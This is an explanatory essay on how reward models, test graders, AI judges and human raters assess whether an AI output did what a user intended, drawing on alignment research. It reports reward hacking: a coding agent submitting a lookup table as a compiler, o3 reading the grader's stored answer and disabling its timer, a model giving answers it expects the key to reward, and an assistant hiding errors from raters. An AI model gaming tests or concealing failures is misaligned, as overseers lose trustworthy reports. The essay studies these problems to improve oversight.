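# How Reward Models and Overseers Learn Whether an AI Did What Was Intended

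## Feedback, graders and what can be checked

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learns to predict text. This makes it fluent but not yet helpful, and developers close much of that gap with feedback. The model produces an output, an evaluator gives a verdict on it, and training makes outputs like the approved ones more likely. An evaluator is anything that gives a verdict on an AI's output, such as a person, a second AI model, or a few lines of code that compare an answer with a stored one.

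Developers would like to know whether an output did what the person who set the task intended, but no instrument measures that. In *The Verification Horizon*, a study of how to reward coding assistants, the Qwen Team (2026) calls tests, scoring guides and learned scores "proxies for intent, never the intent itself". A proxy here is a different property that usually agrees with the intended one and is easier to measure. Evaluators therefore learn from what people can record, such as ratings, test results and known answers. An evaluator trained on these records may track the intention, or it may track something else that happens to fit them.

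### From a verdict to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts on a model's outputs to train it. The policy is the model being trained, the reward is the number it receives for an output, and the grader is whichever evaluator sets that number. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises the procedure as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions and adjusting the model towards the correct ones, often reusing the same questions.

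The adjustment works through probabilities. A policy assigns some probability to every answer it could give, and training shifts the policy's internal parameters in the direction that raises or lowers the probability of the answers it actually gave. How hard each answer pushes depends on its advantage, meaning how far its reward lies above or below a baseline. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey, set out a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the other answers to the same question supply the baseline. If the policy gives a group of answers with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

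advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. (The full method also caps the size of each step and penalizes drift away from a reference model.)

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a function that should count the working days between two dates but gives wrong answers whenever the interval crosses New Year. The grader runs ten tests, each a pair of dates with the correct count, and gives a reward of 1 if all ten pass and 0 otherwise. The assistant, which can read the test file, makes four attempts. The first two each fail at least one test. The third finds the faulty step and repairs it. The fourth replaces the calculation with a table that stores the expected count for each of the ten test pairs.

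The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two failures each get an advantage of −1, and the repair and the table each get +1. Training now pushes towards the table as strongly as towards the repair. The formula cannot distinguish between them because the reward is the only information it gets from the grader.

Mismatches of this kind predate chatbots. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for finishing. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without completing the course.

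The ten-row table has a real counterpart on a much larger scale. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents thirty programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The agents could see and run the first set. The second set was hidden and combined the same features in the way a real user would. One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. The agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted the table as its compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it ranked attempts by their visible score.

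No model was being trained in that experiment; the score was used only to select among finished programs. But a reward equal to the visible score would have ranked the two programs the same way. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Zhao and colleagues found that, far more often, agents made a sincere attempt but wrote features that worked individually and failed in combinations the visible tests did not cover. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

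### Where rewards come from

Where the task allows it, running a program is the grading method that takes the fewest resources. For a mathematics question, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the stored one. In Lambert's example, the question is the sum of the primes below 20, and the answer 77 receives a reward of 1 however the model arrived at it. For code, the program is usually a set of unit tests, each of which runs the code on a known input and compares the output with the expected result. Many set-ups give a reward only when every test passes, as in the example of the working days, while others give partial credit. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Checkable outcomes are results that somebody can verify reliably, such as known answers, passed tests and events that people observe later.

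A grader can be reliable without being faithful to the request. The Qwen Team built coding tasks from real repairs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and accepted a set of tests only if the old code failed it and the repaired code passed. This rules out tests that cannot distinguish the two versions, but it does not guarantee that the tests match the written instruction. The team found tests for behaviour unrelated to the described task, as well as tests that required somebody's typing error as the correct output. Such a grader rewards some wrong solutions and withholds the reward from some right ones, and the policy learns from both. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well with the grader without doing what was intended, as in the example of the ten-row table.

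Many tasks, such as writing a clear explanation or a good poem, have no test that can check the result, so developers rely on human overseers. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that people find it much easier to judge an answer than to write one, which is a large part of why the method works. An overseer can rate one answer on its own, say 4 out of 5, or choose between two. Almost all developers train on the choices and keep the ratings as extra data. The details of the form matter, too. Early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with no option for a tie, so labellers who saw no difference still had to favour one answer. Other interfaces allow ties, or ask only for a thumb up or down. Labellers also follow pages of instructions, which the public seldom sees, on what should count as helpful, truthful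 or harmless.

A programmer who read the four attempts at the date function would spot the ten-row table in seconds. The same programmer might also catch a 2,900-line table among thousands of submissions a day, but training needs a verdict on every attempt, and nobody could afford to have people check them all. Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out while buyer and vendor work out what they want.

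The reward model stretches a limited stock of human judgements over an unlimited number of outputs. It is a model that developers train on human or AI judgements to give any output a score, and the score then serves as the reward. The standard recipe rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Give output A a score r_A and output B a score r_B. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is then

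P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises relative to B's. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, e^−1.5 is about 0.22, and 1 / 1.22 is about 0.82, so the model predicts that labellers will choose A roughly four times in five. As Lambert notes, only the difference matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

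To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and attach a small component that outputs a single number. They show it pairs of outputs in which a labeller has chosen one and rejected the other, and adjust it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. In the pair above, this is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. The adjustment to the scores is also more than four times as strong in the second case. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model can score an output that no person has looked at.

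That one number doesn't separate the reasons behind a labeller's choices, which include helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and personal taste. The model is trained only on the choices themselves. Developers can also build pairs without people's preferences, by labelling a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, or they can skip the pairing and train a model to predict directly whether an answer is right. Both methods turn checkable outcomes into training data for an evaluator.

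An AI judge is a language model that receives the task, one or two outputs, and instructions for assessing them. It can start without being trained as a judge. A well-known prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and several other qualities, disregard the order and length of the answers, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie.

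Such broad instructions leave much to the judge, and developers increasingly replace them with a rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for a particular prompt, each covering one aspect of quality such as factual correctness or tone. The judge assesses the criteria, and a formula usually combines the results into one reward, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). For the date function, a rubric might require that the code work out the count from the dates it receives, handle New Year, and leave the rest of the program alone. The ten-row table would fail the first criterion, provided that somebody thought to write it down. Explicit criteria are easier to inspect and correct than a bare score, but training still rewards the policy for satisfying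 the rubric as the judge applies it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classes rubric rewards as proxies, like other rewards.

Automatic grading still depends on people, who write the tests and supply the comparisons or criteria that go into the reward model and the judge. Yang and colleagues usefully distinguish arrangements in which each new task needs a new human contribution from those in which an evaluator applies an old contribution to new cases. A test suite for the date function belongs to the first kind, since it is useless for any other function. A reward model belongs to the second, and it requires more trust because it must apply a standard to outputs that the people behind it never considered.

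### Mixtures in current training

Few developers now rely on a single source of feedback. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes combining fixed rules, trained scoring models and language models that act as judges. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Trained scoring models give steady signals that take little compute, but policies can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Judges are harder to exploit this way, but their verdicts vary more from one run to the next. GLM-5's developers also include answers by expert human writers, because models that learn only from model output drift into a verbose and formulaic style.

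*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, its developers replaced the conventional reward model, which needs many human labels, with the policy itself, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations. The same network writes and judges, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. The model can therefore use any reasoning ability it gains as a writer when it judges, but it may also overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make itself. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also lists rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2 and Qwen3. It is hard to establish how common such arrangements are, since the survey notes that developers often document them only in part.

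One source of feedback can also be used to check another. The Qwen Team kept tests as the reward for coding but added an AI judge that discards tasks whose tests don't match their instructions, and a monitor that reviews how the policy reached each solution. On three variants of a standard coding benchmark, these additions reduced the share of tasks the policy "solved" by illegitimate means from 28.57% to 0.56%, and raised the share it solved cleanly from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team still expects any fixed grader to become inadequate as the policy gets stronger. This problem is related to over-optimization, in which a policy is trained against a score past the point where true quality stops rising.

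### What the evaluator has learned

The ten tests for the date function are fixed. They will return the same verdicts next year as today, and anyone can read them to see what they detect. Reward models and trained judges, which developers depend on for work that tests can't check, instead learn how to evaluate from data.

Suppose developers collect the test results for many thousands of small repairs like this one and train an evaluator on them, using solutions that passed as good examples and solutions that failed as bad ones. Most of the passing solutions are real repairs, but a few are tables, or code that is right only on the tested inputs, and these are also labeled good. The trained evaluator agrees with the tests almost every time, even on repairs it has not seen before, and the developers use it to grade work that has no tests. It has learned to detect something that passing solutions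 have and failing ones lack, but that could be either doing what the user asked or being able to pass the tests.

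## What "did what was intended" means

An output did what was intended if it really does what the person who set the task wanted. For example, the repair to the faulty date function did what was intended if, when it runs, it does what the user wanted. This is the intended concept, the distinction an evaluator is meant to draw.

Let W be the conditions the person wanted the output to meet, and let E(x) be everything that output x does. Then x did what was intended exactly when E(x) meets every condition in W. The wording of the request is only partial evidence about W, which also includes conditions too obvious to mention, such as not breaking the rest of the program. Test results, the code and the assistant's summary are only partial evidence about E(x). An evaluator has to infer both W and E(x), and can get either wrong.

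People misjudge E(x) even when they have the code. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) looked at solutions by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. After skimming the model's account of its work, peralice suspected the grader was faulty. But the numbers in that account differed slightly from those in the code, enough to change what the solutions did. A mistake about W is harder to catch by inspecting the output, because the output may work perfectly but do a different job from the one the person had in mind.

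### Five concepts close to it

Some other concepts can serve as proxies for the intended concept and are easy to confuse with it. To see how they differ, suppose the user writes, "This should count Monday to Friday. Stop it giving wrong answers when the dates cross New Year." The user wants correct counts for any two dates, and the firm will use them to work out pay. The fully informed rater in the table knows everything the code does and every present fact relevant to the job, but not the future.

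| Solution | Did what was intended | Followed the literal instruction | Passed the ten tests | Rater approves | Fully informed rater would approve | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the faulty step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Returns an error message whenever the dates cross New Year | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Stores the answers to the ten tests in a table | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
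| Handles New Year but skips 29 February; the firm retires the program before the next leap year | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Handles New Year but leaves out public holidays, which the staff contracts exclude without the user knowing | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A separating case is one where the intended concept and a proxy for it lead to different judgments. The error message is a separating case for literal obedience, because a function that returns only an error gives no wrong answers but still doesn't do what the user intended. Literal obedience can also be too strict. If the user had named the wrong function by mistake, an assistant that fixed the faulty one would have departed from the instruction but done what was intended.

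The version with stored answers passes the tests, but a rater who reads the code rejects it. The same rater approves the version that skips 29 February, because the code is tidy and the fault is hard to spot. Approval depends on what the rater notices, so the rater may also reject a correct fix they don't understand.

Giving the rater more information helps, up to a point. Someone who learned everything about the code, and nothing else, would notice the fault in February and still judge the code by the same wishes as before, so their verdict would match the intended one. But a fully informed rater also knows facts about the world, and learning those facts can change the wishes. Once the user learns what the contracts require, they no longer want a count of Monday to Friday. The fully informed rater therefore approves a solution that the user did not want when setting the task.

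Good results depend partly on luck. The fault in February costs nothing because the firm happens to retire the program in time, while a correct repair might cost the firm money by revealing that it owes its staff back pay. Judging by results also leaves open who decides which results are good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. An assistant judged only by results would have a reason to ignore any request it thought unwise.

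### When the intention is unclear

The user in the table had a definite wish. Suppose instead that the request had mentioned only "working days". If the user had Monday to Friday in mind, W is definite, and a question would supply the evidence the evaluator lacks. If the user had never thought about public holidays, the same question would lead them to decide on the spot, and their answer would not report an earlier intention. An observer could not easily tell which of these had happened.

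A person can also be mistaken about what they need. The user wants a count of Monday to Friday and wants staff to receive the right pay, but the contracts rule out having both. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that people intend an action under a description. The user intends the repair as "correcting the count" and not as "overpaying the staff", although it would be both. The definition above follows the description under which the person set the task, so the version that leaves out holidays fails.

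That is a choice, and someone could reasonably prefer the wider purpose, but it is hard to know where to stop. Correct pay serves the firm's good standing, which serves a further purpose, and if the purpose is broad enough, an assistant could present almost anything as what the user really wanted. With the narrower reading, the assistant can still tell the user about the contracts and let the user decide.

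A low rating could mean that the output missed what the user intended, or that the user changed their mind on seeing it. If the user sees a correct count of days and decides that hours would be more useful, the output did what was intended and the user now has a new task. But if the user says that the last day should of course have been included, they may have wanted that from the start.

Timing also matters because an AI judged by what people want after seeing the output could earn a good verdict by persuading them to like it. Fixing W at the time of the request removes that incentive, but it also ignores sincere changes of mind during a long job. A compromise is to judge each step by what the person wanted just before it. This accounts for changes of mind without rewarding persuasion, though the AI's actions would then be as inconsistent as the person's wishes.

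Finally, the person may never have considered the situation. For example, the user may have no view on whether the function should return zero, a negative number or an error when the end date comes before the start date. Some overlooked cases still have an answer. The user never considered that a repair might delete the payroll records, but everything the user does want rules it out. We can say that x did what was intended if E(x) meets W under every reasonable way of filling in the person's wishes, that it failed if E(x) meets W under none of them, and that otherwise there is no fact of the matter.

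Training data seldom allow for that third possibility. A labeller who must answer yes or no will pick one even in those cases, and an evaluator trained on the label will learn the labeller's decision as if it were the user's intention.

### OpenAI's working definition

OpenAI includes its own version of the concept in the Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* used "instructions" in its title and "user intentions" in its summary as though they meant the same thing. The Model Spec of October 29, 2026 separates them. The first of its five core values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's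 *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where instructions don't address the situation.

Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reproduces passages in which OpenAI rejects three of the substitutes discussed above. A model that follows instructions only literally, or that aims at immediate approval, is least useful in the cases its users did not anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own, which OpenAI regards as a threat to human agency. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think again, and may raise such points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. In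 the case of the staff contracts, then, the assistant should mention the holidays and wait for the user to decide.

Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings and ask where it needs to. A new subsection explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's view of what a person wants. Newsroom America notes that the model should not use such inferences to slant an answer toward what it thinks the user would like to hear.

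Faithfulness in this sense differs somewhat from doing what the user intended, because other parties' intentions also count. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A model that refuses a prohibited request complies with the Spec but doesn't do what the user intended. Evaluating such a model therefore requires knowing whose intention to judge it by.

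Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations point to the same verdict. If the literal reading, the user's approval and the user's intention all favour one response, a reader can get the example right without learning which of them to follow. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### The pointers problem

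Even a perfectly clear wish depends on how the user understands the world. The user wants correct counts, and what "correct" means depends on how the user thinks dates, calendars and programs work. An evaluator that understands these things differently has to find what in its own understanding corresponds to the user's idea of "correct". The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote the best-known description of this problem.

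In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world as high as a peaceful one. In other worlds, the pictures include mass graves, usually on a news broadcast, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person objects only to genocides that reach the news.

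To see why, Wentworth models the person as an ideal decision-maker with a causal model M of the world. The model has many variables, X. A few are observations, such as the light reaching the person's eyes. Most are latent, meaning that the person infers them: trees, cars, other people and whether those people are happy. The person has a utility function u(X), which measures how good a state of the world is, and chooses the action a that makes

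E_M[u(X) | do(a)]

as large as possible. This is the average utility the person expects from taking action a, using the probabilities in M. Nobody has to compute u in full to do this. It is enough to work out how the available actions would change it, so u can depend on the happiness of strangers whom the person will never meet or think about.

For the date function, the ten test results are observations. Whether the function is right for every pair of dates is a latent variable, and nobody will ever check every pair.

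Wentworth says that people care about the real state of latent variables, not their own estimates of it. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be living happily, and a comforting false report would not satisfy that wish. Wentworth also says that latent variables are parts of a person's model, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim because the model may be wrong about what exists. A person can want ghosts to be happy, for example. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables a person cares about, and what "correspond" means. An AI that reasons with the person's model inherits its errors. If it uses a better model, that model may lack the variables on which the person's wishes depend.

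Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of the results, does not avoid this problem. People cannot work out all the consequences of an action, their models of the world may predict those consequences badly, and some actions may not fit their models at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's world-view. Watching what people do is no better, because their behaviour depends on their estimates. It therefore reveals little about what they would want if those estimates were wrong, and nothing about things their choices never affect.

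Wentworth took the name of the problem from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, and it covers several separate difficulties. People can't evaluate everything they care about. Their behaviour also fits too many explanations, because a person who pursues a goal sensibly can act exactly like one who wants the opposite and pursues it in a self-defeating way. Both difficulties would remain even if the AI and the person shared every concept. A third difficulty is the mismatch between their models, and a fourth is the risk that an AI will change what people want to make it easier to supply.

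Depression illustrates the mismatch. Suppose that people think of it as a single condition, while an AI's more accurate model contains only symptoms that reinforce one another. The AI should not aim to convince people that depression has gone, and using their cruder picture would waste its knowledge. A more promising test is whether, by people's own standards, the AI's model tracks what they care about better than theirs does. Patients already apply something like this test when they trust a good psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own. The test lets people decide what counts as a better model. It also suits evaluators well, since a user may trust a reviewer to recognize a correct program that the user could not recognize alone.

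Some critics think the problem is smaller than it looks, because a person who wanted any ghosts that exist to be happy loses nothing if there are none. That is a fair answer for an isolated wish, but it works less well for someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, and who would not know what to want without them. That person is in the same position as the user who never considered reversed dates, but has far more at stake.

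A more serious objection is that a capable AI will understand what people mean by their words, so a plain English description is enough to identify a thing. Language models, which learn from human writing, make this much more plausible than it was in 2020. Current coding assistants rarely misunderstand "working day". But the same word can still mean different things to a person and an AI. For example, an engineer's idea of a fusion power plant may include safety rules that an AI's more abstract idea leaves out.

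An AI can also understand what a person wants and still not do it. For example, training might reward an AI whenever a person presses a button, and the person might promise to press it in return for a design for a fusion power plant. The AI could know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that nobody will notice until after the button is pressed. Someone has to arrange the feedback so that it rewards the design the person meant. This seems to be a separate problem, about motivation. An alien might come to share the human concept of happiness after a long conversation and still not care about happiness. For ordinary tasks given to language models, getting training to use a shared concept is probably harder than finding one.

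### Applying the concept, scoring by it and acting on it

The alien can apply the concept of happiness but does not act on it. With evaluators and policies, it helps to separate applying a concept, scoring by it, and acting on it. A model can apply the intended concept if, given a task and an output, it can tell whether the output did what was intended. It scores by the concept if its verdicts as an evaluator depend on whether the output did what was intended. A policy acts on the concept if it chooses its outputs because they do what the person wants.

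A language model asked whether a table of ten stored answers is a proper repair will very likely say no. After developers train the same model as a reward model on test results, it may still give the table a high score. A policy that can describe exactly what is wrong with the table may also submit it anyway.

People can check a grader's scores directly. OpenAI uses one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade other models' answers against the Model Spec using rubrics. To check the rubrics, people label sample answers as compliant or not, and OpenAI compares these labels with the grader's verdicts. When a label and a verdict differ, reviewers look for an error in the rubric, in the grader's reading of it, or in the human label. This comparison shows more than asking the grader to explain the intended standard would, because it tests whether the scores follow that standard on the sample answers.

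Good scoring does not guarantee good action either. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognized during training that a published answer was wrong, but suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway. In such situations, the model sometimes gives the answer it expects to be rewarded. This is reward-seeking, which means conditioning behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

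Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the gap is general in current systems, and that the part of a model that talks with users does not control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who gave the Soviet government apparently sincere reassurances and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky's evidence is his own experience with two models and a single incident, so his claim about how these systems work inside remains a conjecture. Less evidence is needed for the practical warning that an assistant can explain very well what a user wanted, and a reward model built from it may still not score by that concept. How the reward model scores depends on what it learns from the training labels.

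## The argument that checkable outcomes can teach the concept

For tasks whose answers people already know, developers can produce labels that leave little room for dispute. The hopeful view of evaluators is that a model trained on enough of these labels can learn to judge whether an output did what was intended, and can then judge work that nobody is able to check. The argument for this view has four premises.

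1. *Possession.* The language model from which developers build the evaluator can already apply the intended concept.
2. *Agreement.* On the training cases, the labels match what the person who set the task intended.
3. *Selection.* Training on these labels leads the model to score by the intended concept, and not by some other property that fits them.
4. *Transfer.* A model that scores by the concept on the training cases also gives right verdicts on cases nobody can check.

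If all four hold, checkable outcomes are enough to produce an evaluator that people can rely on where their own checking gives out.

The argument asks surprisingly little of the labels. If they had to teach the concept from nothing, developers would need examples of everything a person might want, including the conditions too obvious to mention. If the model already has the concept, the labels only have to pick it out. Suppose the model could score by any of a million distinctions. Twenty yes-or-no labels would single one out, provided each label eliminated half of the distinctions still in the running, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. (A label on which two distinctions agree eliminates neither, which is the main trouble with selection.)

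The model's concept doesn't have to match the human one exactly, either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, compares AI motivations with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar inputs, without sharing our exact concepts. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in AI systems smarter than people. An evaluator with a slightly odd idea of "working day" is much less dangerous, at least until someone trains a policy hard against its scores.

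### Checking the output and checking the process

When nobody can check an evaluator's verdicts, relying on it means trusting the process that produced it. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* counts a property as verified once somebody has justified confidence in it, even if they haven't inspected anything. A buyer who measures how much electricity a solar cell produces is using output-focused verification, while a buyer who accepts the cell because its maker has a long record of good ones is using process-focused verification. An independent auditor's report on the cell still counts as checking the output, but a report from an auditor on the maker's payroll does not, because whatever makes the maker unreliable may make the auditor unreliable too. By this standard, a network that judges its own answers, as in DeepSeek-V4, is closer to the auditor on the payroll.

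Pure output checking, where it doesn't matter who produced the output, is rare. One example is factoring, since anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. How much a test shows usually depends at least a little on who made the thing being tested. Passing ten tests is decent evidence that a repair works if the programmer never saw the tests, but poor evidence if the repair came from an assistant that could read the test file. Carlsmith thinks much of the difficulty of controlling advanced AI comes from a shift from checking outputs toward trusting the process that produced them. As AI systems become more able to mislead people, or work in ways people can't follow, checking an output directly justifies less confidence.

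His remedy is "epistemic bootstrapping". People start with the outputs they can check and the institutions they already trust, use these to find out which AI systems deserve trust, and then use those systems to check more. In one of his examples, physics problems come in three levels of difficulty, and people can check answers only on the first two. Developers train an AI on level one and test it on level two. If it does well there, they have some reason to expect good answers on level three. The transfer premise is the same inference applied to verdicts instead of answers.

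The inference fails if the AI can tell which levels people can check and behaves differently on the third. Carlsmith therefore requires a further argument that the AI either cannot do this or would not want to. Any statement of the hopeful argument should include this requirement, because a model that was gaming the evidence would also do well on level two.

Carlsmith also discusses the hypothesis that, for most relevant tasks, people who can check whether an output has some property can train a capable AI to produce outputs that have it. They do this by repeatedly detecting failures and giving feedback against them. An evaluator's verdict is itself an output, and developers can check it when they know the answer, so the hypothesis would cover evaluators on those cases. He doubts that the hypothesis holds for every checkable task, because an AI that wanted to resist could avoid ever trying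 the behaviour that training would reinforce.

All of this assumes that people correctly judge the cases they believe they can check. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, treats evaluation accuracy as a separate problem, even for behaviour that is safe to test. He writes that rewarding an AI for lies or undetected cheating may give it bad motives, although it is an open question which flaws in the feedback lead to which dangers. The rest of this section covers possession and agreement, and the next two sections cover selection and transfer.

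### Does the model already have the concept?

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and much of it is hard to predict without working out what somebody wanted. Suppose a user in an online discussion reports that a function miscounts days across New Year, a volunteer submits a table of ten stored answers, and a reviewer replies. A model that recognizes that the table isn't what the user wanted will predict the reply better than one that doesn't. Tracking intentions also reduces errors in predicting customer complaints, contract disputes and teachers' comments on essays, even though none of these texts has a label for intention.

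The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth developed, gives a more general reason to expect shared concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet almost nothing about the individual molecules affects what happens a metre away or a minute later. Temperature and pressure carry nearly all the information that does. Let X be the full detail of one part of the world and Y the state of some distant part. A good abstraction is a summary S(X), much smaller than X, for which

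P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | S(X))

Once a learner knows the summary, the remaining detail hardly improves its predictions. The hypothesis is that most everyday concepts, such as trees and cars, are summaries of this kind, and that very different learners will settle on roughly the same ones because there are few good alternatives.

A user's intention affects the original request, any complaint about the output, the wording of a second attempt and whether the user pays the bill, so a single variable that helps explain all of these is useful to a model. Sceptics expect human and AI concepts to overlap most for things like electrons, less for concepts about what to do, and least for concepts that involve the thinker's own workings. For instance, an AI might have no counterpart of "easy to understand" because nothing takes effort for it in the way things do for people. On that view, a model should find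 it easy to represent the user's wish for correct counts, but harder to represent the wish for code that colleagues find readable.

Talking with recent models makes it much easier to believe that they have the concept, and in 2023 this set off a dispute about how much that matters. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, had stated the older worry that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that a formal specification might fit human intentions badly. Soares therefore discussed machines that learn what to value, including from labelled data. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky worked, had thought it hard both to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person can, and to make an AI care about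 the outcomes that function rates highly. Barnett thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first problem, so MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than before.

Barnett argued that people could ask GPT-4 which outcomes were good and get plain-language answers almost as faithful to human values as an average person's. He distinguished this from merely understanding those values, since a model that understood them might still lie about them or keep silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people.

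Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He saw the difficulty as getting values into an AI's preferences, not just its predictions. Progress on prediction helps, he wrote, in the way that smoother ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that this did not address what he had written. Others, trying to locate the disagreement, noted that human values take so much information to state that an AI is unlikely to acquire them by chance, but that "ask the language model what is good" is a very short instruction. A critic objected that "telephone a stranger and ask" is just as short and solves nothing. The reply was that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model built into the system could have all the context the system has.

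Barnett has the stronger argument about whether evaluators have the concept. The function he describes is an evaluator, and a reward model only has to score correctly, not care about the user. Yudkowsky's distinction matters for the policy, and also for the evaluator once developers start training it, because a model can apply a concept without basing its scores on it. A judge as good as an average person will also make the same kinds of mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them.

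Defenders of Yudkowsky's position argue that models should learn knowledge more easily than values because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which correct them. A model that is wrong about chemistry will make such predictions, but wrong preferences needn't spoil any prediction, so nothing corrects them. Their opponents reply that developers decide what training penalizes, and that if half the training cases test for the wanted behaviour, wrong preferences are penalized as much as false beliefs. That seems right, but the correction then depends entirely on the labels, which can move an evaluator only towards whatever they reward. More knowledge doesn't remove this dependence, because a model that knows more about people understands better both what they intend and what a hurried reviewer will let through.

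METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives some direct evidence on whether models have the concept. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. o3 instead wrote code that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a function that the grader needed to measure the running time. METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Unlike the agent that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners, which had no concept of what a boat race was for, o3 apparently could tell what the user wanted.

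The ten answers concern one plan on one task, and METR found that on some other tasks o3 reliably judged its reward hacking to be in line with what users intended. A question in that form may also arouse suspicion, so the answers would be stronger evidence if they could be compared with o3's answers about honest solutions. Still, they make it hard to argue that o3 cheated because it lacked the concept. Reminders also had little effect. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs.

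We can therefore be fairly confident that the model has the concept in flagrant cases, where it only has to recognize that looking up the answer isn't solving the problem. We can be less confident about cases like the overlooked 29 February, where judging the output takes skill as well as an understanding of what the user wanted.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Even a model that grasps the concept perfectly will learn something else if the labels depart from it. Labels can depart from the concept because the rater doesn't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages to where the user will never see them. A screen without errors might mean that the installation succeeded, or that it failed and the assistant hid the errors. If the rater takes such screens as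 a sign of success, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

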